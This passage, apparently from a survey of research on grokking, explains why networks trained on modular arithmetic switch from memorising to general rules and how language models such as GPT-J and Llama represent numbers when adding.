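Nanda and colleagues had already followed the two circuits through training in their network for addition modulo 113. They measured progress in two ways, both based on the five frequencies the finished network relied on. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the rule improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the rule for answers it had memorised.

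| Phase | Passes through the training set | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Excluded loss levelled off, restricted loss kept falling and test loss dropped suddenly |

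The network had therefore learned most of the rule before test loss began to improve. The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when weight decay removed what remained of the table and the squared weights fell fastest.

The invented example shows how a gradual shift from the table to the rule can make accuracy jump. Suppose the rule supplies x of the margin of 10 on the training examples, and the table supplies the rest. On an unseen sum, the rule still adds x to the right answer's score, but the table might add 10 − x to a wrong one. The network then answers correctly only once x passes 5. If x rises at about the same rate for all sums, they all become correct at about the same time. Varma and colleagues found that accuracy does change sharply with the ratio between the two circuits' scores. In one of their runs, the rule contributed more than the table to the right answer's score by step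 1,500, but test loss began to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. They warn that their method tends to overestimate the rule's share.

Restricted loss uses the kind of filter that made a lookup table look like a rule. But it stayed high while Nanda and colleagues' network was memorising, so the filter alone didn't create the result. The rise in excluded loss is stronger evidence because it shows that the network had begun to depend on the frequencies found in the final network. Both measures require knowing those frequencies, so they can explain a jump afterwards but can't predict it.

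### How long the delay lasts

*Omnigrok* had attributed the delay to the norm of all the network's weights. Plotted against this norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high below a critical value and low everywhere above it, where many solutions overfit. The test loss is U-shaped and lowest in a narrow "Goldilocks" zone. A network that starts with large weights fits its training examples outside the zone and generalises only after weight decay has reduced the norm. *Omnigrok* supports this by showing that larger starting weights can induce grokking. Varma and colleagues accept this explanation for tasks such as image recognition, but expect something else to delay learning of the rule in arithmetic.

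*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) intervenes on the norm to test whether networks must be in the zone to generalise. It reports that networks learning modular arithmetic generalised as their norm reached a critical value, which varied by only 1 to 2 percent when the share of the data used for training doubled. When the researchers held the norm above that value, the networks still grokked, but later. Raising the norm by 10 percent roughly doubled the delay. Varying the norm changed the time to grok by a factor of about 19, compared with about 2 for the learning rate.

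This result is consistent with circuit efficiency. At any fixed norm, the more efficient circuit gives higher scores and a lower training loss, so training can still reduce the loss by moving towards the rule. The steep delay law didn't fully hold for sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether a few relevant bits contain an odd number of ones.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the delay in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. If the squared norm shrinks by a constant fraction at each step, the time it takes to fall from one level to another depends on the logarithm of their ratio:

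$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \propto \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}.$$

$T_{\text{mem}}$ is the step at which the network passes 99 percent accuracy on training examples, and $T_{\text{grok}}$ is the step at which it does so on unseen examples. The two norms are those of the memorising network and the network after grokking, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks.

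For addition modulo 97, the squared norm fell on average from 4,297 to 307, a factor of 14. The training settings shrink each weight by 0.1 percent per step, and so the squared norm by about 0.2 percent. At that rate, the predicted delay is ln(14)/0.002, or about 1,320 steps, compared with a measured delay of 950. The rate fitted to the training runs was slower, about 0.14 percent per step, which would raise the prediction to more than 1,800 steps.

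The law predicts the direction of most effects correctly but often gets their size wrong. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the predicted delay fell from 1,679 steps to 1,004, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. The law also implies that halving the learning rate should double the time to grok if the norms don't change. The learning rate multiplied by the time to grok should then stay constant, but it rose from 1.68 to 10.04 as the learning rate fell. In a separate test on 60 runs, predictions made soon after memorisation were off by 34.6 percent on average, and nearly all were too long.

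Weight decay had the expected effect only within a certain range:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 at each | |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | |

The failures at the two ends probably have different causes. Truong and colleagues stopped the runs with the weakest decay, 0.01, after 15,000 steps. Runs with a decay of 0.1 needed 12,700 steps, so 15,000 were probably too few to show whether the weakest-decay runs had failed permanently or just needed longer. With very strong decay, the weights never grew large enough to fit the training examples. Plain gradient descent failed in this way even at a decay of 1.0, where AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's steps separately, succeeded every time.

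By contrast, networks trained on sparse parity had no high-norm table for weight decay to remove, and they generalised without grokking. In all 15 runs, they learned the test examples at about the same time as the training examples or slightly earlier. Their squared norm also ended 1.6 to 2 times higher than when they first fitted the training examples.

### Model size and the race to memorise

A small network can also generalise without the delay. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) compare how fast transformers of different sizes memorise and generalise. They trained two-layer networks on half of all division problems for ten prime moduli between 97 and 139, and recorded when accuracy on the other half reached 99 percent. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same networks on equally large sets of problems with random answers.

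Song and Ye found that some networks generalised with no delay, rather than grokking, even though their estimated capacity was well above what they needed to hold the table. They estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorising the training half for p = 113 takes about 55,000 parameters.

The reason seems to be that larger networks both memorise and generalise faster, but memorisation time falls more steeply with size. In the fitted curve, memorising a dataset takes about 3,100 passes when it fills half of a network's capacity and about 37 when it fills a tenth. Small networks therefore learn the rule before they finish memorising the table. Beyond a certain size, networks memorise the table first, and grokking appears.

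The ten moduli fell in almost the same order whether ranked by the size at which the two measured times crossed or by the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988). Grokking typically began at a size 32 percent below the crossing point. Song and Ye counted any delay that occurred in all ten runs, even a delay of one pass through the data, so their onset marks the first consistent delay, which can be much shorter than the gaps in the best-known examples.

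They also used their fitted curves to predict that no model size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. Five combinations of model size and modulus did grok consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none they tried did at 193, 197 or 199. The general trend held, but the boundary was not sharp. The approach did worse when they varied weight decay. They could locate both the crossing and the onset in only 19 of 42 cases, and the model sizes at which the two occurred agreed poorly.

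### Does the preference depend on fine-tuned settings?

Grokking can be very sensitive to training settings, which might suggest that the preference for rules comes from careful tuning. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports results for networks of about 12,000 parameters trained on 80 percent of the table for addition modulo 10. With no weight decay, 20 percent of runs grokked, compared with 27 percent at a decay of 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and none at 1.0. Nanda and colleagues used a decay of 1.0 successfully on a larger network and task, so a value that works in one experiment can fail in another.

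Much of this sensitivity concerns whether training finds the rule in time, not which circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments come closest to isolating efficiency, because the networks started with the rule already in place. In those experiments, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the outcome. They also found that, on small datasets, networks starting from the rule ended with a lower training loss than networks starting from random weights, so training from scratch had missed a better solution.

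A delay before generalising isn't a sign that weight decay favours the algorithm either. Song and Ye's small networks learned the rule without a delay, and Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and test loss disappears when a network has enough data. A study that counts only delayed generalisation would miss these cases.

The best solution depends on the strength of weight decay and the amount of data. If weight decay is strong enough, even the circuit with the smaller penalty is penalised by more than the benefit of right answers, and the best network has weights close to zero. Addition modulo 10 has only 100 possible sums, so a table of 80 may have a small enough penalty to compete with the rule. Nobody has measured the two penalties in that network, and its failures could equally come from the difficulty of finding the rule.

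The runs that grokked with no weight decay are harder for the theory to explain. Varma and colleagues call the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits in a similar way. Generalisation can also break down without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that lost its accuracy on unseen cases after about ten million training steps. Unlike ungrokking, this happened with the original training data intact, and circuit efficiency doesn't predict it.

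## What favours compact solutions when there is no weight decay?

Networks can learn modular arithmetic without weight decay, though less reliably. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their best-known division run. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer on 40 percent of the pairs for addition modulo 97. With a little weight decay, accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to 100 percent long after the network had fitted its training pairs. Without weight decay, accuracy also eventually reached 100 percent, but it rose gradually.

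Other networks never generalise. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained a network with two hidden layers, without weight decay, on 40 percent of the pairs for addition modulo 113. It fitted those pairs but stayed at chance on the rest. They attribute this failure to rounding errors.

### How rounding can stop training

A network that has fitted every training example can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights, without changing any of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that updates soon pointed largely in this direction, especially in the output layer.

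The scores then grow until the computer can't calculate the loss accurately. If $m$ is the right answer's lead over all the wrong answers combined, then

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

At a lead of 17, $e^{-m}$ is about 0.00000004. The gaps between 32-bit numbers near 1 are larger than this, so $1+e^{-m}$ rounds to exactly 1. The loss becomes 0, and so does the gradient that would raise the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) put the cutoff at a lead of about 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers.

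Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the precision. With larger training sets, networks began to generalise without weight decay, then stopped improving when the collapse set in. Higher precision delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further. Setting the right answers' gradients to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way. When the researchers replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores, networks that had been stuck at chance learned modular addition without weight decay.

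That replacement also changes the loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. Barron and colleagues instead rewrote the standard calculation to preserve the small term while keeping the loss mathematically the same. They trained networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard calculation, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 61 percent, then fell to 23 percent when the lead hit the 32-bit cutoff. With the rewritten calculation, accuracy rose smoothly to 85 percent.

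The sudden fall came from an interaction between rounding and Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. While rounding kept gradients near zero, that average shrank. When the gradients grew again, dividing them by the small average produced a very large step.

Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly serves to prevent these errors and the runaway scaling behind them. It probably does more than prevent the errors. With a weight decay of 0.2, Barron and colleagues' networks reached 100 percent on the same task, although another optimiser setting also differed. Varma and colleagues' networks lost a rule they had already learned when training continued on too few examples. Rounding is an unlikely cause, because those experiments used 64-bit precision to reduce rounding problems, according to Barron and colleagues.

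How easily a network can memorise also matters. Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-bit code instead of its own input unit, which made the table harder to memorise. The network then generalised without weight decay or a delay.

### Larger margins

Rounding can explain why a network stops improving, but not why it was moving towards the rule. One candidate is a drift towards larger margins. In networks where scaling the weights scales the scores, the margin on the hardest training example is

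$$\text{margin}(\theta) = \|\theta\|^L\,\gamma(\theta),$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the weight norm, $L$ is the number of layers and $\gamma$, the normalised margin, is the margin after rescaling the weights to norm 1. Earlier proofs that Prieto and colleagues cite show that gradient descent tends to keep increasing $\gamma$ after it has fitted every example. A network can therefore move towards solutions that need less weight for the same margin even while its total norm grows. This would fit Prieto and colleagues' runs with the modified softmax, in which the norm rose substantially as the networks generalised.

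A made-up model shows why this drift favours the rule and why it can be too slow. Suppose there is only one wrong answer, and the rule and the table each have a single weight, $u$ and $v$. The rule produces twice as much margin from the same squared weight:

$$m = 2u^2 + v^2, \qquad \text{loss} \approx e^{-m}.$$

Gradient descent then changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 4u\,e^{-m}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 2v\,e^{-m}.$$

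The rule's weight always grows twice as fast as the table's in percentage terms. Suppose the network has memorised its examples, with the table contributing 10 to the margin and the rule 1. When the total reaches the 32-bit cutoff of 16.6, the table contributes 14.5 and the rule 2.1. Their contributions would be equal at a total margin of 200, where the gradient is far too small for training to make progress. Weight decay keeps the margin down, so the gradient stays large enough for the shift from table to rule to continue.

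Prieto and colleagues also tested an optimiser that discards the part of the gradient pointing along the current weights. Each small step leaves the norm almost unchanged, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the direction of its weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113, without weight decay, got every unseen pair right within 400 steps.

### Why the largest margin gives Fourier features

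Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove that the largest normalised margin requires Fourier features in one kind of network. It has one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each of which squares its input, and it trains on every pair for a prime modulus p. In any solution with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases. The margin is

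$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}.$$

The proof begins with a neuron's average effect on the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. This is proportional to

$$\sum_{j\neq 0} \hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j),$$

where $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ are the strengths of frequency $j$ in the neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights. Because each term multiplies three strengths, concentrating them pays off. If all three equal 1 at one frequency, the product is 1. Splitting the same squared weight evenly between two frequencies reduces each strength to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, for a total of only 0.71.

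The whole network still needs every frequency (56 for p = 113) to maximise its margin, because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, not the average score of the wrong answers. Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that gets every pair right without single-frequency neurons, but its margin is smaller.

The theorem measures weights by adding the cubes of the neurons' norms, whereas ordinary weight decay adds the squares. Splitting a neuron's work among several copies can leave the sum of cubes unchanged, but splitting it equally between two copies raises the sum of squares by 26 percent. The requirement to use every frequency therefore may not carry over to ordinary weight decay. In experiments with an ordinary squared penalty and ReLU neurons, about 90 percent of the strength in a typical neuron's input weights was at one frequency.

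The theorem describes which solution is best as the penalty on weights approaches zero, but gradient descent may not reach that solution. The theorem also assumes training on the full table, so it explains the choice of features but not how well they work on unseen pairs.

A large margin doesn't guarantee the right rule either. Lyu and colleagues studied a simple network that first spreads its weight over all the inputs and later concentrates it on a few. When only 3 of 100,000 inputs mattered, the later solution was right and the network grokked. When the answer depended on all the inputs, the network first got every test example right, then its test accuracy fell to nearly 50 percent, which is chance level. They call this misgrokking. So pressure towards large margins helps only if the true rule is among the solutions with large margins.

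### From fixed features to learned ones

The first solution a network finds may generalise badly because its features have barely changed from their random starting values. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute grokking to a late move away from such features. In lazy training, the weights $\theta$ stay close enough to their starting point $\theta_0$ that the network behaves like

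$$f(\theta) \approx f(\theta_0) + \nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is a weighted sum of fixed features, given by the starting gradients. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that a network that keeps its starting features fixed must train on at least a constant share of all possible examples to generalise on modular addition, however large the modulus. This is because the numbers are arbitrary symbols to an untrained network, so its features are equally suited to addition and to every version of the addition table with the symbols shuffled.

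Networks that learn features and keep their weights bounded can learn from a smaller share of the possible pairs as the modulus $p$ grows. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that about $p^{5/3}$ of the $p^2$ pairs $(a, b)$ are enough for learning to choose the right answer $c$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. That share falls as $1/p^{1/3}$, so it halves when the modulus grows eightfold. Experiments with moduli from 113 to 613 fitted this pattern.

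They also found that the features changed negligibly until the network had fitted its training pairs, and then changed a lot. Starting with smaller weights made feature learning begin earlier and could remove the delay completely. These results support Kumar and colleagues' explanation of the timing.

Lyu and colleagues calculate the timing for networks that start with large weights and have a small but non-zero weight decay. If the starting weights are $\alpha$ times a fixed size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, the change from fixed features towards a large-margin solution happens at around

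$$t \approx \frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

As in Truong and colleagues' law, the delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights, in this case back to the fixed size. Until then, the weights are so large that tiny changes in their direction are enough to fit the data. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the predicted delay grows without limit, so this theorem can't explain generalisation without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues suggest that gradient descent's own drift towards larger margins can then lead to generalisation, but less suddenly.

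Some networks leave lazy training on their own. Kumar and colleagues observed grokking without regularisation in shallow networks trained to match target values by squared error. Such a network can't keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, because larger scores can overshoot the targets. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, so avoiding runaway scores isn't always enough for a network to generalise.

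The gradient alone can also build Fourier features. For a two-layer network with squaring neurons, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives a stepwise process in which training repeatedly stalls and then adds a Fourier feature.

### Simplicity as volume

Another possibility is that training ends at general solutions because more settings of the weights produce them. Singular learning theory measures this by how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks around a solution as the standard gets stricter. For settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the volume is roughly

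$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is now the local learning coefficient, not the strength of weight decay. If every one of $d$ parameters matters separately, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. It is smaller when parameters can change together without affecting the output.

For a learner that samples weights in proportion to how well they explain $n$ examples, a region's score, called its free energy, is approximately

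$$F \approx n\,L + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average training loss and lower is better. With 3,000 examples, a coefficient that is 50 lower makes up for an average loss that is 0.13 higher. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower coefficient wins once there are enough examples.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive the coefficient for networks with one layer of squaring neurons. For modular addition, each distinct neuron typically adds (3p − 1)/2, up to a maximum. They also found that estimates of the coefficient during training tracked the start of generalisation. They treat which solution the theory favours separately from when training reaches it, because the theory describes an ideal sampler. Gradient descent with random batches of examples can resemble such a sampler, but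 Prieto and colleagues' networks used every training example at each step, so their training had no noise from random batches.

### Simplicity as a short description

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measure how far they can compress a trained network. They simplify the weights as much as possible without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compress the result with an ordinary file compressor. The file size, plus the fixed size of the decompressor, is an upper limit on the length of the network's shortest description. The file size rose as networks memorised modular arithmetic and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, it rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

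Description length therefore doesn't fall automatically. But softmax collapse could also have stalled the unregularised networks, so their failure doesn't prove that gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions by itself.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, found a similar fall in a 48-layer transformer learning arithmetic modulo 97. They replaced each weight with one of four symbols according to its rank within its layer, then estimated how complex a program would have to be to generate the patterns of symbols. Using ranks keeps the estimate from falling just because weight decay shrinks the weights. The estimate dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the network began to generalise. Later in training, skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 hardly affected accuracy. However, at least some of these runs used a weight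 decay of 1, which may have caused both the generalisation and the simpler patterns.

Networks can also simplify after they generalise. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds shortest paths in graphs, trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. Training reduced its circuit to the ideal ten parameters long after the network had generalised.

### Simple for a transformer

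The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) use RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations are meant to be easy for a transformer to learn. They conjecture that a transformer tends to solve a task on inputs longer than any in training if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. The conjecture also requires training examples varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on those examples.

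Ordinary addition is awkward to write in RASP-L. The program has to find the matching digits of two numbers of varying length, but RASP-L restricts calculations with positions. Writing the answer from left to right also requires computing the carries first.

Two changes to the format make the program shorter. One puts the same marker before digits with the same place value, so 36 + 59 becomes a3b6 + a5b9, and attention can match the markers. The other writes the answer from right to left, so each step needs only two digits and the previous carry. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers trained with markers could add longer numbers than they had seen, especially with reversed answers. Reversing the digits makes a large difference to what a transformer learns, though it barely changes the length of an ordinary computer program for addition.

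Later theory supports part of the conjecture. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on a broad family of tasks. The learner uses a penalty based partly on weight size to choose among transformers that fit the shorter inputs. The proof therefore doesn't show that gradient descent would make the same choice without a penalty.

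### The same algorithm in circuits of different sizes

Networks that learn the same algorithm can differ in how compact they are, which suggests that generalising doesn't mean finding the most compact network. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 113, changing only the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights led to grokking, and small ones to ordinary learning, in which accuracy on unseen pairs rises without a long delay. Both kinds of network learned Fourier features, but some that learned steadily were up to five times as compressible as those that grokked, measured by how many small weights the researchers could delete before accuracy fell.

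This advantage appeared only under some settings and disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. In an extreme case, deleting 95 percent of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5 percent, but the clean single-frequency neurons were already breaking down. Compressibility had no clear relationship with the local learning coefficient, so these two measures of simplicity don't necessarily agree.

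The learning rule can change a circuit's size as well. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and counted how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were in use. If $a_j$ is the norm of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

It equals 256 if all the neurons have the same outgoing norm and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight.

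Networks trained with Adam and a small weight decay used about 154 neurons. When the researchers rescaled every neuron's gradient to the same size, without changing its direction, the count rose to 254. The networks still used the same Fourier algorithm, and their training loss, margin and weight norm changed by only a few percent. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

The rescaled networks learned the rule without shrinking, so learning it does not require a smaller circuit. In the ordinary runs, the circuit did shrink during the delay before generalisation. Sager and colleagues explain the difference by comparing each neuron's gradient with the other terms in its update. A neuron with a weak gradient falls out of use because weight decay shrinks it faster than the gradient can rebuild it.

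A similar loss of neurons can happen without weight decay. Adam divides by the average gradient size plus a small constant, and this constant nearly stops updates to neurons with very small gradients. A small circuit can therefore result from the details of the optimiser. The smaller circuits adapted to subtraction about twice as fast as the larger ones, but the larger ones were less affected when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

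### A rule among memorised errors

A network can also learn the rule while storing many exceptions to it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on half of the pairs for addition modulo 113 and replaced up to 80 percent of the training answers with random wrong ones. Large networks fitted the wrong answers too, and at 80 percent they generalised poorly. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the filtered network got nearly all unseen pairs right, even at 80 percent. The discarded frequencies held most of the memorised errors.

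A filter that isolates waves can make a lookup table look like a rule, so the result needs independent support. Liu and Lu found that the phases of the remaining waves were related in the way addition requires, and their filter doesn't impose that relationship. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports the same relationship in the most wave-like neurons of networks trained with up to 30 percent wrong answers. At 30 percent, accuracy on unseen pairs fell below 1 percent.

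The rule can be worth learning even when most of the answers break it. With 80 percent noise, the right answer still appears 20 percent of the time, compared with about 0.7 percent for each wrong one. Listing all 6,384 training answers without the rule takes about 6.8 bits per answer. Using the rule and listing the exceptions takes about 6.2 bits per answer, or roughly 4,200 fewer bits in total. If the rule takes fewer bits than that to describe, the shortest description of the data includes both the rule and the stored errors.

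Liu and Lu's main runs used weight decay, so we can't infer from them what gradient descent would do alone. However, they show that a network's failure on unseen cases is weak evidence that it lacks a general circuit.

### Which explanations compete?

Margin maximisation and circuit efficiency are nearly the same explanation. Both rank solutions by how well they separate the right answer from the wrong ones for a given size of weights. In circuit efficiency, weight decay moves the network towards the better solutions, whereas in margin maximisation the gradient itself does. The change from fixed to learned features explains why the first solution generalises badly and why a better one may come late. It doesn't determine which features the network ends up learning, so it is compatible with a pressure towards large margins.

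Volume and description length are more distinct from margins. Sager and colleagues' smaller circuits could lose more neurons than the larger ones before failing, although their margins and norms were almost the same. A pressure towards large margins alone would hardly distinguish between these networks, but a pressure towards short descriptions might. The evidence that simplicity in either sense causes generalisation is weaker than the evidence for margins, because it is mostly measurements that change as networks generalise. For margins, by contrast, Prieto and colleagues changed the optimiser and got generalisation without weight decay.

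A better test would use a task where the largest-margin solution has a longer description than its competitor, and train without weight decay using Barron and colleagues' corrected loss. Abudy and colleagues' string tasks could be a starting point, because penalties on weight size and on description length already lead to different networks on those tasks.

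## Do language models add with one algorithm or many heuristics?

Language models seem to add short numbers with many partial rules that draw on a shared representation of numbers. Studies of single neurons have found heuristics that each favour certain answers for a limited set of inputs. Studies of how models represent whole numbers have found something closer to the rotation algorithm that small networks use.

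Results from small networks may not carry over to language models. A network that learns modular addition trains only on sums, repeating the same few thousand many times, whereas sums are rare in a language model's training data and scattered through prose, code and tables. The weights a language model uses to add also process other kinds of text. Arithmetic makes up little of its training loss, so rules that get common sums right may lower that loss nearly as much as an exact procedure would. Ordinary addition also doesn't wrap around to 0 at a modulus, so the model has to represent the size of the sum as well as its position on a circle.

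The usual test for a generalising circuit, which is whether the model can solve sums held out of training, is also hard to apply. Nobody held two-digit sums out of the training text, which may state many times that 36 + 59 is 95. Researchers therefore have to judge from the model's internals and its mistakes.

### Neurons that follow partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open-weight models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". Each number, including the answer, is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers.

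Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers compute the answer. In Llama3-8B, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average. The right answer's score, relative to the highest score, kept 96 percent of the full model's advantage over a model with every part averaged out. This test shows which parts of the model do arithmetic, but not how they do it.

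To find out how a language model does arithmetic, researchers looked at single neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get most answers right. One neuron is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. Others respond to an even first number, or to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the right answer's score only slightly, but few wrong answers get all the same increases. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both. If a third rule favours answers from 130 to 165, only 158 fits all three.

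An automatic procedure then compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems that each rule picks out. It counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60 percent. For each operation, this matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one rule. The researchers had drawn up the list of rules by looking at activity patterns, and they acknowledge that the list reflects what people find recognisable.

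Two ablations tested whether the rules matter:

- Switching off all the neurons of one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by 29 points on average, from about 95 percent. Other problems suffered less.
- For each problem, the researchers predicted from its numbers and answer which rules should help, then switched off neurons that follow them. Accuracy fell much more than when they switched off equally many neurons of other rules.

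The second result is stronger, because it predicts which neurons a problem needs from the numbers alone.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more neurons whose rules applied, but together those neurons supported the right answer slightly less. Some neurons also do not activate on problems that their rules should cover.

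They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons that kept their role until the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. The model showed no sudden switch between mechanisms of the kind seen in grokking. However, step 23,000 was the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier phase of memorising.

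Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table. The rules are fewer than the sums they cover. For addition, 3,200 neurons are important, while a table of all sums with results up to 1,000 would have about 500,000 entries. But each neuron has thousands of weights, so the rules still need many parameters.

### Numbers on a helix

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that Fourier features were critical to addition in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on arithmetic, and examined how these features arise from pretraining. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for similar features in models that hadn't been fine-tuned on arithmetic. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues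 studied two of the same models, so differences between models can't fully explain why the two papers reach different conclusions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vector for a number $a$ with nine quantities: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods,

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

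The matrix $C$ places these quantities in the residual stream. A point that circles while it moves along a line traces a helix. The period of 10 gives the ones digit, the period of 2 separates odd from even, and the position along the line gives the number's rough size.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it with a wrong first number and overwrote the vector at that number's token. Replacing it with the full vector for the correct number raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. Using only the helix fitted to that vector raised the score by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the vector and 3.09 for a fit with powers of $a$. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, including division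 by 5, so models may also represent numbers in other ways.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

For 36 + 59, the period-10 circle puts the numbers at 216° and 324°. Their angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after a full turn, the position of 5. On the period-100 circle, 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. If each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of its distance from the sum, and all four count equally, the scores are:

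| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 and 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 and 100 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 and 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

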